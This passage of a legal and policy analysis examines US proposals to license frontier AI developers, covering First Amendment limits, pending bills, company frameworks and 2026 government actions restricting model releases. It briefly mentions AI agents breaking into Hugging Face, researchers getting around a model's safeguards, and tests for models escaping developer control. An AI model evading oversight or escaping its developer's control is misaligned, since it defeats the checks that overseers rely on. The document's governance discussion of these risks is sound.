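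The Court has also refused to extend *Red Lion* to economic scarcity. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), it struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right of reply in newspapers, although the law's defenders pointed out that few cities still had competing papers. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), it declined to apply the broadcast rule to cable television and said that a poorly functioning market was not enough to justify doing so. Calvert (2026), in *Speech Technologies Change, But Robust First Amendment Principles Must Not*, relies on a 2011 decision about violent video games to oppose weaker protection for new media in general.

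The parallel with broadcasting would be much closer if the government supplied the computing power. It could give developers free capacity on a public cloud on the condition that they do safety testing, much as the FCC asks broadcasters for public service. The Constitution would still limit conditions aimed at speech.

Danger is a better reason than scarcity for licensing AI developers, and it is the reason medicines must be approved before sale. But medicines are not speech, and if a model or its answers count as speech, danger alone may not be enough to justify licensing.

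### The rule against prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government order that stops a communication before it happens. American courts distrust prior restraints more than punishments after the fact, because the public never gets to judge what the government suppressed. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government said publication would harm national security.

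A licence need not ban anything outright, so courts apply a somewhat different test to it. The leading case began when Ronald Freedman showed a film in his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state admitted that the board would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) because the procedure gave exhibitors too little protection. An exhibitor whose film the board rejected had to start a lawsuit, and in one earlier case the first court ruling had taken four months. The Court required three safeguards:

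1. The censor must go to court and prove that the law does not protect the film.
2. Before a judge rules, the censor may hold up the film only for a short, fixed period.
3. The judge must decide promptly.

Other court decisions require precise licensing standards, so that officials cannot refuse a permit because they dislike the message. The FCC's public interest standard would almost certainly be too vague if courts did not apply a separate rule to broadcasting.

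Some permits do not require the full *Freedman* procedure. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court upheld a permit requirement for large park gatherings that applied regardless of what the organisers wanted to say. The city had to have adequate standards and allow court review, but it did not have to start the lawsuit when it refused a permit. The constitutionality of an AI licence depends in large part on whether it more closely resembles a park permit or film censorship.

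Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think a carefully written licensing law would survive a free speech challenge. They treat restrictions on releasing models as an administrative prior restraint, which is lawful if the statute sets clear standards, requires prompt decisions, provides for judicial review and makes the government justify any refusal. They think a law that classified AI research as secret would be much harder to defend, because it would be a classic prior restraint and the government would have to show direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

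How strictly a court reviewed a licensing rule would depend largely on what its safety tests measured. A judge might treat a test of whether a model tries to escape its developer's control as a test of conduct, and ask only whether the rule substantially serves an important government interest. A requirement to block instructions for biological weapons restricts text because of its subject, so a judge might apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. Mark and Scher think the government could meet even this standard, citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution without requiring proof that an attack was imminent.

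That precedent is helpful but less close than it looks. Congress had banned help to named terrorist organisations, whereas refusing a model a licence would also cut off millions of ordinary users, nearly all of them harmless.

The burden of proof is an even harder problem. Mark and Scher want developers to demonstrate safety before they get approval, but they also accept that the government must justify a refusal. Both requirements can hold if the developer has to run the tests and hand over the results, while the agency has to convince a judge that those results show a serious danger. But the developer then wins when the evidence is inconclusive. Many supporters of licensing want the opposite, especially for risks that nobody yet knows how to measure.

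### Is a model speech?

The nearest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and posting its source code (the human-readable version) on the internet counted as export. A panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled in 1999 that source code was expression and that the licensing scheme lacked the *Freedman* safeguards. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place.

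In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said that judges should also consider what the code does. The Second Circuit applied that idea in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), after a magazine posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but still upheld an order to take it down, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

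Model weights are billions or trillions of numbers that no human reads. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights serve mainly as instructions to a machine, whereas programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other. Mark and Scher agree, and compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. They read the Ninth Circuit as denying protection to object code, but the panel left that question open. They think the algorithms used to train a model are probably protected, since engineers write and discuss them.

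On the other side, Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source. He also thinks that the First Amendment protects a developer's design choices as a form of editorial control, an argument also made in the brief filed in Anthropic's lawsuit. The legal scholar Peter Salib denies that a model's outputs are anybody's protected speech, but would give them the lesser protection the law gives to tools for speaking and listening.

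*Corley* suggests that this dispute may matter less than it seems. A model can be partly expressive and still have functions the government may regulate, such as breaking into computers. A law aimed at those functions would have a fair chance of being upheld under most of these theories.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any regime for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is good advice for supporters of licensing as well as critics, because if Congress left the protections out and a court later decided that weights were speech, the court could strike down the whole licensing law.

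### Licences to train, to release and to publish weights

A licence to train raises the smallest speech problem, because a training run is a physical process that uses chips and electricity and communicates nothing to the public. The same is mostly true of internal deployment. A developer refused a licence could still publish its research and criticise the agency. It could object that the government may not suppress speech by restricting the materials used to produce it, citing the Supreme Court's 1983 decision to strike down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink. A requirement that applied to every run above a certain size, and covered only security and dangerous abilities, should survive that objection. A licence that told developers which values to train into a model would be much more vulnerable. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, warns that regulating the documents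 in which developers set out those values raises First Amendment problems.

Releasing a model to customers is closer to speech because millions of people use it to write, read and learn, so the agency should expect to need the *Freedman* safeguards. These carry fairly little risk when the developer runs the model on its own servers, because it can withdraw the model after release. If the agency runs out of time and the model goes on sale, new evidence can still justify taking it down.

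Publishing weights is the most awkward case. Weights may be the least speech-like part of a model, but publishing them closely resembles printing. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the developer also permanently loses control of them. *Freedman* allows only a brief delay, after which the speaker may go ahead unless a judge has ruled otherwise. A missed deadline for a film means that some people see a film they might not have seen, but for weights it could give anyone who wants it permanent access to a dangerous model.

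The agency could avoid much of this problem by starting its tests early. If developers had to report their plans when training began, government testers could spend months on a model before the developer applied to publish it. The short legal deadline would run only from the application, and a judge could then see finished test results within days.

Current US export law mostly exempts software that its owner has published. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog traces the exemption to the First Amendment value of free access to information. The government's January 2025 rule on exporting advanced models also exempted published weights, according to *The open weight paradox*, so a developer could avoid the licence requirement by publishing its model's weights. The government began to rescind the rule in May 2025.

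Even a refusal that a court upholds may not keep information from the public for long. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. About six months later a newspaper published a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped its case.

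## Proposals to license AI developers

Congress has never required a company to hold a licence before training or releasing an AI model. By early December 2026, though, legislators had written several bills that would let the government stop a dangerous model. One of them would require companies to get approval before releasing any advanced model.

### Early proposals, 2023 to 2025

In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability and take the licence away from any company that broke its safety standards. The subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework that September. Under it, an independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses, such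 as facial recognition. Licence holders would have to test their models before release, report harmful incidents and submit to audits.

Anderljung and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, considered two points at which a government could require a licence. A deployment licence would be required after training, when the regulator can test the finished model. A development licence would be required before training, when the regulator has much weaker evidence, but it would cover dangers that arise before any customer uses the model, such as theft of the weights. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the most dangerous AI work.

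In the 118th U.S. Congress, Senate bill S. 5616 would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and cloud computing. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the federal government came to worry more about overregulation and opposed states that tried to regulate frontier AI themselves. Altman also changed his mind, telling senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

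Congressional interest revived after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Within days of the news, a House bill proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

### The current proposals

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, in September 2025. It would require developers of the largest models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing anything.

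Anthropic and OpenAI each published a framework in June 2026. Anthropic (2026) wants developers to test for catastrophic risks and publish the results. It also wants the government to be able to block or deter unsafe releases, and offers several designs for that power. OpenAI's framework starts from recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), which includes an annotated copy of the framework, calls this idea the document's "spine". OpenAI expects self-improvement to create problems that existing institutions cannot handle, and wrote that "societies will need ways to shape the trajectory of AI development".

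The most detailed bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its main provisions come from a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. The bill came only seven weeks after the draft, which is fast for Congress, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

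Senate leaders John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were separately negotiating a bill in September that would give developers a legal duty to design their products to prevent catastrophes, and would let the government block the release of some unsafe models. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, adds that the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing about who would run the safety tests. In a letter to Senate leaders that week, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other organisations asked for the government to set the standards and for independent audits to be compulsory.

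Three more proposals followed in the autumn. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Beyer said in the announcement that they were still asking experts for advice on the text (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft came out about two weeks later. At about the same time, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representative Lori Trahan released a revised version of the FRONTIER Act, which she had cosponsored. Obernolte has not formally joined her, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

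None of these proposals is law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Who would need permission

Most of the proposals single out frontier developers by training compute, finances or both. S. 2938 uses compute alone, and covers any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic suggests a lower compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but would cover only developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

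The July version of the FRONTIER Act has three tiers. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer. A "large" frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. For a "very large" one, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A company must meet both financial thresholds to move up a tier, and the sums include its affiliates, so it could not avoid a higher tier by putting its research in a subsidiary.

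Three invented companies show how much the choice of threshold matters. Alder is a large developer that keeps its weights secret. Birch is a mid-sized company that sells models to businesses. Cedar is a small laboratory that publishes its weights and earns almost nothing. All three companies have had steady revenue and spending for three years.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run (operations) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
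| AI revenue per year | $8 billion | $600 million | $10 million |
| AI research and development spending per year | $12 billion | $700 million | $250 million |
| Anthropic's framework | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| S. 2938 | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Very large tier | Not covered | Lowest tier |

Cedar's budget is realistic. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 83 million hours to do 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $170 million, or less with newer chips.

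Every scheme covers Alder, but they differ on Birch and Cedar. Anthropic's framework covers Birch because of its revenue and exempts Cedar, although Cedar used three times as much computing power as Birch and will give its model to anyone in the world. If Birch's revenue fell to $450 million, it would be exempt too, even with the same model. S. 2938 covers Cedar but not Birch.

Financial tests spare small companies the cost of compliance. A small developer's model may also be well behind the best ones, in which case a regulator with a limited staff would do better to watch Alder. But the harm a model can do depends on its abilities, and Cedar's decision to publish is the only one in the example that nobody can reverse. Ending the financial exemption for developers that plan to publish the weights of a very large model would deal with this problem and add little burden for anyone else.

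Compute thresholds also go out of date. If better methods let Cedar train an equally capable model next year with half the computing power, or 6 × 10²⁵ operations, neither S. 2938 nor the FRONTIER Act would cover the new model. The July FRONTIER Act would let the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the threshold but not lower it, although safety would require lowering it as methods improve. Anthropic expects the computing power needed to train a dangerous model to fall, and suggests that a test of capabilities might eventually replace the compute threshold.

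The FRONTIER Act could also unintentionally cover some companies, because it counts a model's original training run as well as any later modification toward its threshold. A start-up that spent a few thousand dollars adapting Cedar's published model might therefore qualify as a frontier developer, depending on how a court read the definition.

### What a developer would have to file

Under S. 2938, the Department of Energy would itself test AI models for dangers such as loss of control or use as a weapon by an adversary. It could demand a model's code, training data and weights, and some of the tests would be secret.

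Anthropic's framework relies much more on published documents. A developer would test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make any of these worse. It would publish its safety rules, a report with each important new model, and an overall assessment of its risks every six months. An independent evaluator with access to the unredacted documents and the best models would then publish a review. Anthropic's demanding goal for the risk assessments is that a reader with only the public information could reach a similar overall conclusion to someone who has seen everything.

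The FRONTIER Act would place more requirements on larger developers. Cedar would have to publish a report on its model's intended uses and on the results of any catastrophic risk assessments required by its own safety framework, though the bill would not require Cedar to have such a framework. It would also have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under Anthropic's proposal. A large developer would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. It would also have to send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.

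The July bill requires the report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so Cedar could publish its report and its weights at the same time. It would then be too late to prevent any danger the report revealed.

A developer could leave trade secrets and security details out of its public reports. Redaction is sensible when the details would help someone steal a model, but the developer would be the first to decide what to remove. The July bill would let federal and state officials, but not ordinary citizens or researchers, challenge redactions in the most important reports, those on very large developers. It would also exempt reports submitted to the government from freedom of information requests.

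Unlike an application for a power plant certificate, these filings would not require a developer to explain why a new model is needed.

### Who judges, and by what standard

Under S. 2938, a developer that released a model without taking part in the programme would owe at least $1 million a day, but the bill does not require the model to pass the tests before release. If the Department of Energy found that Alder's model could help a novice build a biological weapon, Alder could still release it once it had handed over everything the department had asked for. The results would mainly help Congress decide on permanent rules.

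The July FRONTIER Act would give the central judgement to private organisations. The Under Secretary would license "independent verification organizations", and every very large developer would have to hire one. An organisation applying for a licence would submit its testing methods, its staff's qualifications and a plan for keeping up with new technology. Before granting it, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that its methods were good enough.

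At least every six months, the verifier would send a report on the developer to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it planned to do about any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether the plan was adequate. A developer that hid information or missed a deadline would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

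The bill does not clearly penalise a company that answers honestly that it will not fix the problem. The penalties in this part are for failing to hire a verifier, give access or submit reports. The Under Secretary could perhaps close this gap by writing rules on when corrections are mandatory, but it would be safer for Congress to write a duty to make them into the statute.

The verifier applies an unusual standard, under which precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $30 billion in benefits and has a 2 percent chance of contributing to an accident that costs $500 billion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so on the most natural reading the model passes. A limit on the risk alone, such as a rule that the chance of a disaster must be below one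 in 10,000, would block it.

This standard allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. If Alder could persuade its verifier that the benefits were $60 billion, it could justify twice the risk. Alder's customers and shareholders would receive much of the benefit, while the victims of an accident might have received none. Forecasts of benefits are also easy to inflate, and a verifier may know a lot about testing for cyberattacks but very little about how much a model will add to the economy.

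The standard leaves out most of the harms people worry about. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This does not cover a translator's lost income or a chatbot that harms thousands of users one at a time. A verifier would therefore weigh all of a model's benefits against only some of its harms, though the excluded harms may be good subjects for other laws.

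Under Anthropic's framework, an agency would act when a developer had skipped a required report, or had used an evaluator who was unqualified, biased or short of time. It would also act when the developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation had found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. One optional limit would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. This would protect developers from officials with a grudge, but if a developer and its evaluator both missed a danger that government scientists had found, the agency could do nothing unless it also found a fault in the review.

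The newer bills give officials more to decide. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards. The MONITOR Act would instead rely on independent verifiers, but a developer would still need approval before releasing an advanced model. The bill would in effect write into law the practice that has developed around Executive Order 14409. In September, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) had called for independent monitors inside the companies and a law requiring every developer to accept them. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.

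A government standard at least makes clear who is accountable for a bad decision. If officials approve a dangerous model, voters can blame the president. They would have more trouble knowing whom to blame if a private verifier had approved it, using its own methods, under a licence that an official had granted two years earlier.

### What the government could stop

The July FRONTIER Act forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement contains little more than names, addresses and owners, and the bill gives the Under Secretary no grounds to refuse one, so the requirement is weaker than a licence. The penalty for operating without filing a statement is $10,000 a day, which over a year would cost Alder $3.65 million, or less than 0.05 percent of its revenue.

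The bill's main power is the emergency order, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would apply to every frontier developer, including Cedar.

If Alder's verifier concludes that a new model could soon escape Alder's control and cause a disaster, the verifier must tell the Secretary as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. After a preliminary determination, the Secretary can issue a provisional order, but must first give Alder notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too urgent. The order takes effect when Alder receives it.

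Alder has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order, although the Secretary may have chosen the hearing officer. The provisional order expires after 45 days. If Alder waits until the tenth day and the Secretary uses all 30, the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order with a written finding. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

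These short periods are one of the bill's best features because an official who does nothing loses the power to keep a model off the market. Under an ordinary licensing law, the applicant has to wait until the official acts. The Secretary must also send every order to Congress within three days, and must publish the final ones.

The court provisions are weaker because no court could review a provisional order before a final one existed, except to hear a claim that the section or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. A developer that accused the Secretary of punishing it for criticising the president might have to wait six weeks to make its case to a judge, and might never get the chance if the order expired. ABC, by contrast, could ask a judge to stop the FCC's review of its licences while that review was under way. If an order restricted speech, the delay in court review could also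 conflict with the rule against prior restraint.

On the other hand, the bill makes this procedure the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not use another law to avoid the hearing and written finding. Developers might accept the strong emergency power in exchange for that protection.

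A company that ignored an order could owe $10 million a day, or $900 million over the 90 days of a final order. Alder earns about $2 billion in 90 days, so it might still make more money by ignoring the order if the model brought in most of its revenue. Its executives would probably worry more about prison, since a wilful violation could carry a sentence of up to ten years.

In Cedar's case, the order would be useful only before the weights were published. It would bind Cedar, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted together with them, but not a stranger who had already downloaded the weights. The Secretary would therefore need to know Cedar's plans in advance, but the July bill would not require Cedar to register or warn anyone before publishing.

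The word "imminent" also limits the power. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". That definition fits a model that is already attacking hospitals, but it fits less well if a model's weaknesses might lead to a disaster in two years, or if nobody knows how dangerous the model is. Anthropic's framework would not always require such urgency. It would let the agency ban a developer from releasing further models until the developer corrected its violations and, in extreme cases, make it restrict a model already in use.

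Anthropic also suggests that the agency might have to go to court for each remedy. In an emergency it could act first, but its order would end after a fixed period unless a judge upheld it. This procedure is slower than the FRONTIER Act's but much safer for free speech, because the government has to sue and win.

The SAFE AI Act would also give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model. These would take effect almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of its other rules would take 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem. Alder might release several generations of models in that time. The delay is partly caution, but an agency also needs time to write standards, take comments on them and recruit people who can test frontier models. Congress could shorten the delay by requiring developers to follow their own published safety plans until the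 official standards were ready.

### Licensing a model, a company or a verifier

The easiest type of licence to understand is one for each model, where the regulator examines the model and decides whether the company may release it. If the next version is worse, the regulator can refuse that version without closing the company. But companies keep changing models after release. Alder might add a web browser, let the model work on a problem for longer, or train it further on customers' requests. The regulator would have to decide which of these changes needed a new approval, and the July FRONTIER Act leaves a similar question to later rules.

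In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating companies rather than individual models. They suggested that the rules could apply to companies whose spending on AI research passed a threshold, possibly $1 billion a year. A regulator would look at how a company protected its model weights, supervised its staff and managed its risks, as a bank examiner looks at a whole bank rather than each loan.

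This approach suits internal deployment particularly well. Alder's researchers may use dozens of unfinished models in a month that may never have a name or a release date. An inspector who can look at Alder's whole operation does not need to decide which of these counts as a new model. Rules that apply to the whole company also keep working when a developer gets better results from less training compute.

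The main weakness is Cedar, which spends only a quarter of the suggested amount. A company licence is also hard to take away. Revoking Alder's because of one bad model would cut off millions of customers, so the agency would probably hesitate for a long time, as the FCC has with television stations. Licensing the company would give the public even less of a say over particular models, because Alder could release whatever it liked while its licence lasted. Pramila Jayapal's proposal for national AI charters would have the same problem unless the charter also set conditions for each release.

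*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a more indirect method, in which the government would license private bodies to verify that developers meet standards. Developers could choose to submit to one of these bodies, and in return the law would protect them from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. Ball hoped that private bodies would have more expertise than an agency and could change their rules faster. A body that let standards decline could lose its licence.

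The July FRONTIER Act also relies on licensed verifiers, but on different terms. Very large developers must hire one, and the Act protects the verifier from lawsuits but not the developer. If a verifier held a valid licence when it assessed a model that later caused a disaster, the victims could sue it only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Few organisations would agree to verify Alder's models if one mistake could bankrupt them, but a verifier that cannot be held liable for negligence has less reason to be careful.

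The market for verifiers would also be very small. Perhaps half a dozen companies would fall into the very large tier, and under the July bill they would choose their own verifiers. A verifier with two clients could lose half its income by annoying one of them. Anthropic calls this danger "evaluator shopping". It suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign good ones to developers at random, and that a common industry fund could pay them. Random assignment seems a much better protection than conflict-of-interest rules, which would still let developers pick their verifiers. The July bill would instead have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on whether verifiers were independent.

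The threat of losing their licences should make verifiers stricter. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. However, the clearest proof that safeguards were inadequate would be a catastrophe.

A sensible law might combine these methods by licensing the largest companies and requiring both continuous inspection of their internal use of models and a separate approval before anyone, large or small, publishes the weights of a model above a certain capability. Private verifiers could do much of the testing, but a publicly accountable official would make the decision.

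### Which decisions each proposal covers

The proposals cover release better than any other decision. MONITOR would require approval before a release. SAFE, both versions of FRONTIER and the Senate negotiators' draft would let the government block a dangerous model, and Anthropic's framework would let it ban releases after a violation. S. 2938 would only require a developer to submit to testing first. Publishing weights counts as a release under most of these schemes. The July FRONTIER Act expressly lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a substantial modification, which requires a new report.

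Neither S. 2938 nor Anthropic's framework would require developers to get permission before starting a training run, although Amodei has since called for the government to have the power to block training that poses an unacceptable risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend a run, but only after finding that the model, which may be half finished, poses an imminent danger.

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to control the speed of development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require a certain amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. A limit on inputs could cover the size of Alder's next training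 run before Alder had spent anything on it.

SAFE would require a company to test a model before using it internally. The July FRONTIER Act would have verifiers examine the risks of internal use at very large developers, and the Secretary could stop that use in an emergency. Anthropic's framework would make developers publish assessments of those risks, but the bans it suggests are on deployment, and it does not specify whether they would cover a model used only within the company.

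Few provisions in these proposals concern access or price. An emergency order could stop Alder from serving particular groups of people, but Alder could still refuse customers and set its own prices. The government could also make a company withdraw a dangerous model, but it could not make one keep a useful model running, so the proposals would not help people who missed GPT-4o.

### Safe enough, or wanted?

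Anthropic's framework, S. 2938 and, as far as their published descriptions go, SAFE and MONITOR address danger and would not require a developer to show that anyone wanted its model. One of the limits Anthropic suggests would even forbid the agency to favour or hold back a developer for reasons unrelated to its models' evaluation record or dangerous capabilities. If a large majority of Americans opposed a model because it would replace teachers, the agency could not block it for that reason.

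The July FRONTIER Act comes closer because its verifiers must consider benefits, though these can differ from what people want. For example, a model might save employers $30 billion by replacing workers who would much rather have kept their jobs, and a verifier could count the savings without asking the workers. The bill requires the usual notice and comment, so the public could comment on the general rules for verifiers, but it would have no hearing on Alder's model.

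A good reason to leave public demand out of these laws is that a public demand test would be as vague as the FCC's public interest standard, and a president could misuse it in the same way. A safety test gives officials something specific to check, and a judge can compare their decision with the evidence.

Congress could instead make the broad choices itself and leave the agency to apply them. It might decide, for example, that no company may let AI systems do AI research without human supervision, or that training runs may grow only by a set amount each year. These are decisions about what kind of development the public wants, and legislators can defend them in an election. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI decide whether to impose such limits and how strict to make them.

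## Approval systems already operating in the United States and China

Congress has not passed any of these bills, but since June 2026 American officials have used an executive order, an export law and informal requests to influence which frontier models go on sale, when, and to whom. China has had published rules since 2023 that require companies to register public chatbots.

### An executive order and an export ban

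President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It concerns "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency identifies through classified tests of their hacking and other cyber abilities. Under a "voluntary framework", a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order states that nothing in this part of it authorises mandatory licensing. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), Trump rejected an earlier draft that gave the government 90 days because of concerns that it would stifle innovation.

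The 30-day period applies to release to trusted partners, not to the public. The order sets no limit on how long only those partners may have a model, as Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out. If a developer gave the government a model on 1 March, chosen banks and hospitals could have it by 31 March, but a school or start-up might wait indefinitely.

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the administration took a much more forceful step. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbade Anthropic to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to its newest model without a licence from his department. The ban covered both versions the company had released on 9 June: Fable 5, for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for selected cybersecurity partners. It applied even to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.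 Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. The company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone, including American customers.

The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. The Act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never on this scale.

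The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find several software flaws. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It later reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but without the government's evidence, outsiders could not tell whether the ban was a sensible precaution or an overreaction.

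On 26 June Lutnick wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. He attached a list of the partners. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupted harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government expanded early access to important new models, computing power for testing, and advance copies of its reports on security threats. The new filter would apply to Fable 5's users, who had no part in the talks that produced it.

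### GPT-5.6 and the choice of early users

In June, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

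OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 began on 26 June with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Decoder reported that Altman told employees the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". OpenAI's public account was milder, describing sharing customers' names with the government and receiving feedback, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI called the preview a short-term step and objected to making this kind of process "the long-term default".

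The Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. A source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the administration gave the company a "green light" on 7 July, and GPT-5.6 went on general sale two days later. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also said it had received a green light, and that Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary.

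These talks were fast partly because officials did not have to hold a hearing, take comments or write a decision that a judge could review. Fable 5 was off the market for 19 days and GPT-5.6 was restricted for 13, while Wisconsin allows up to 360 days for a decision on a power plant.

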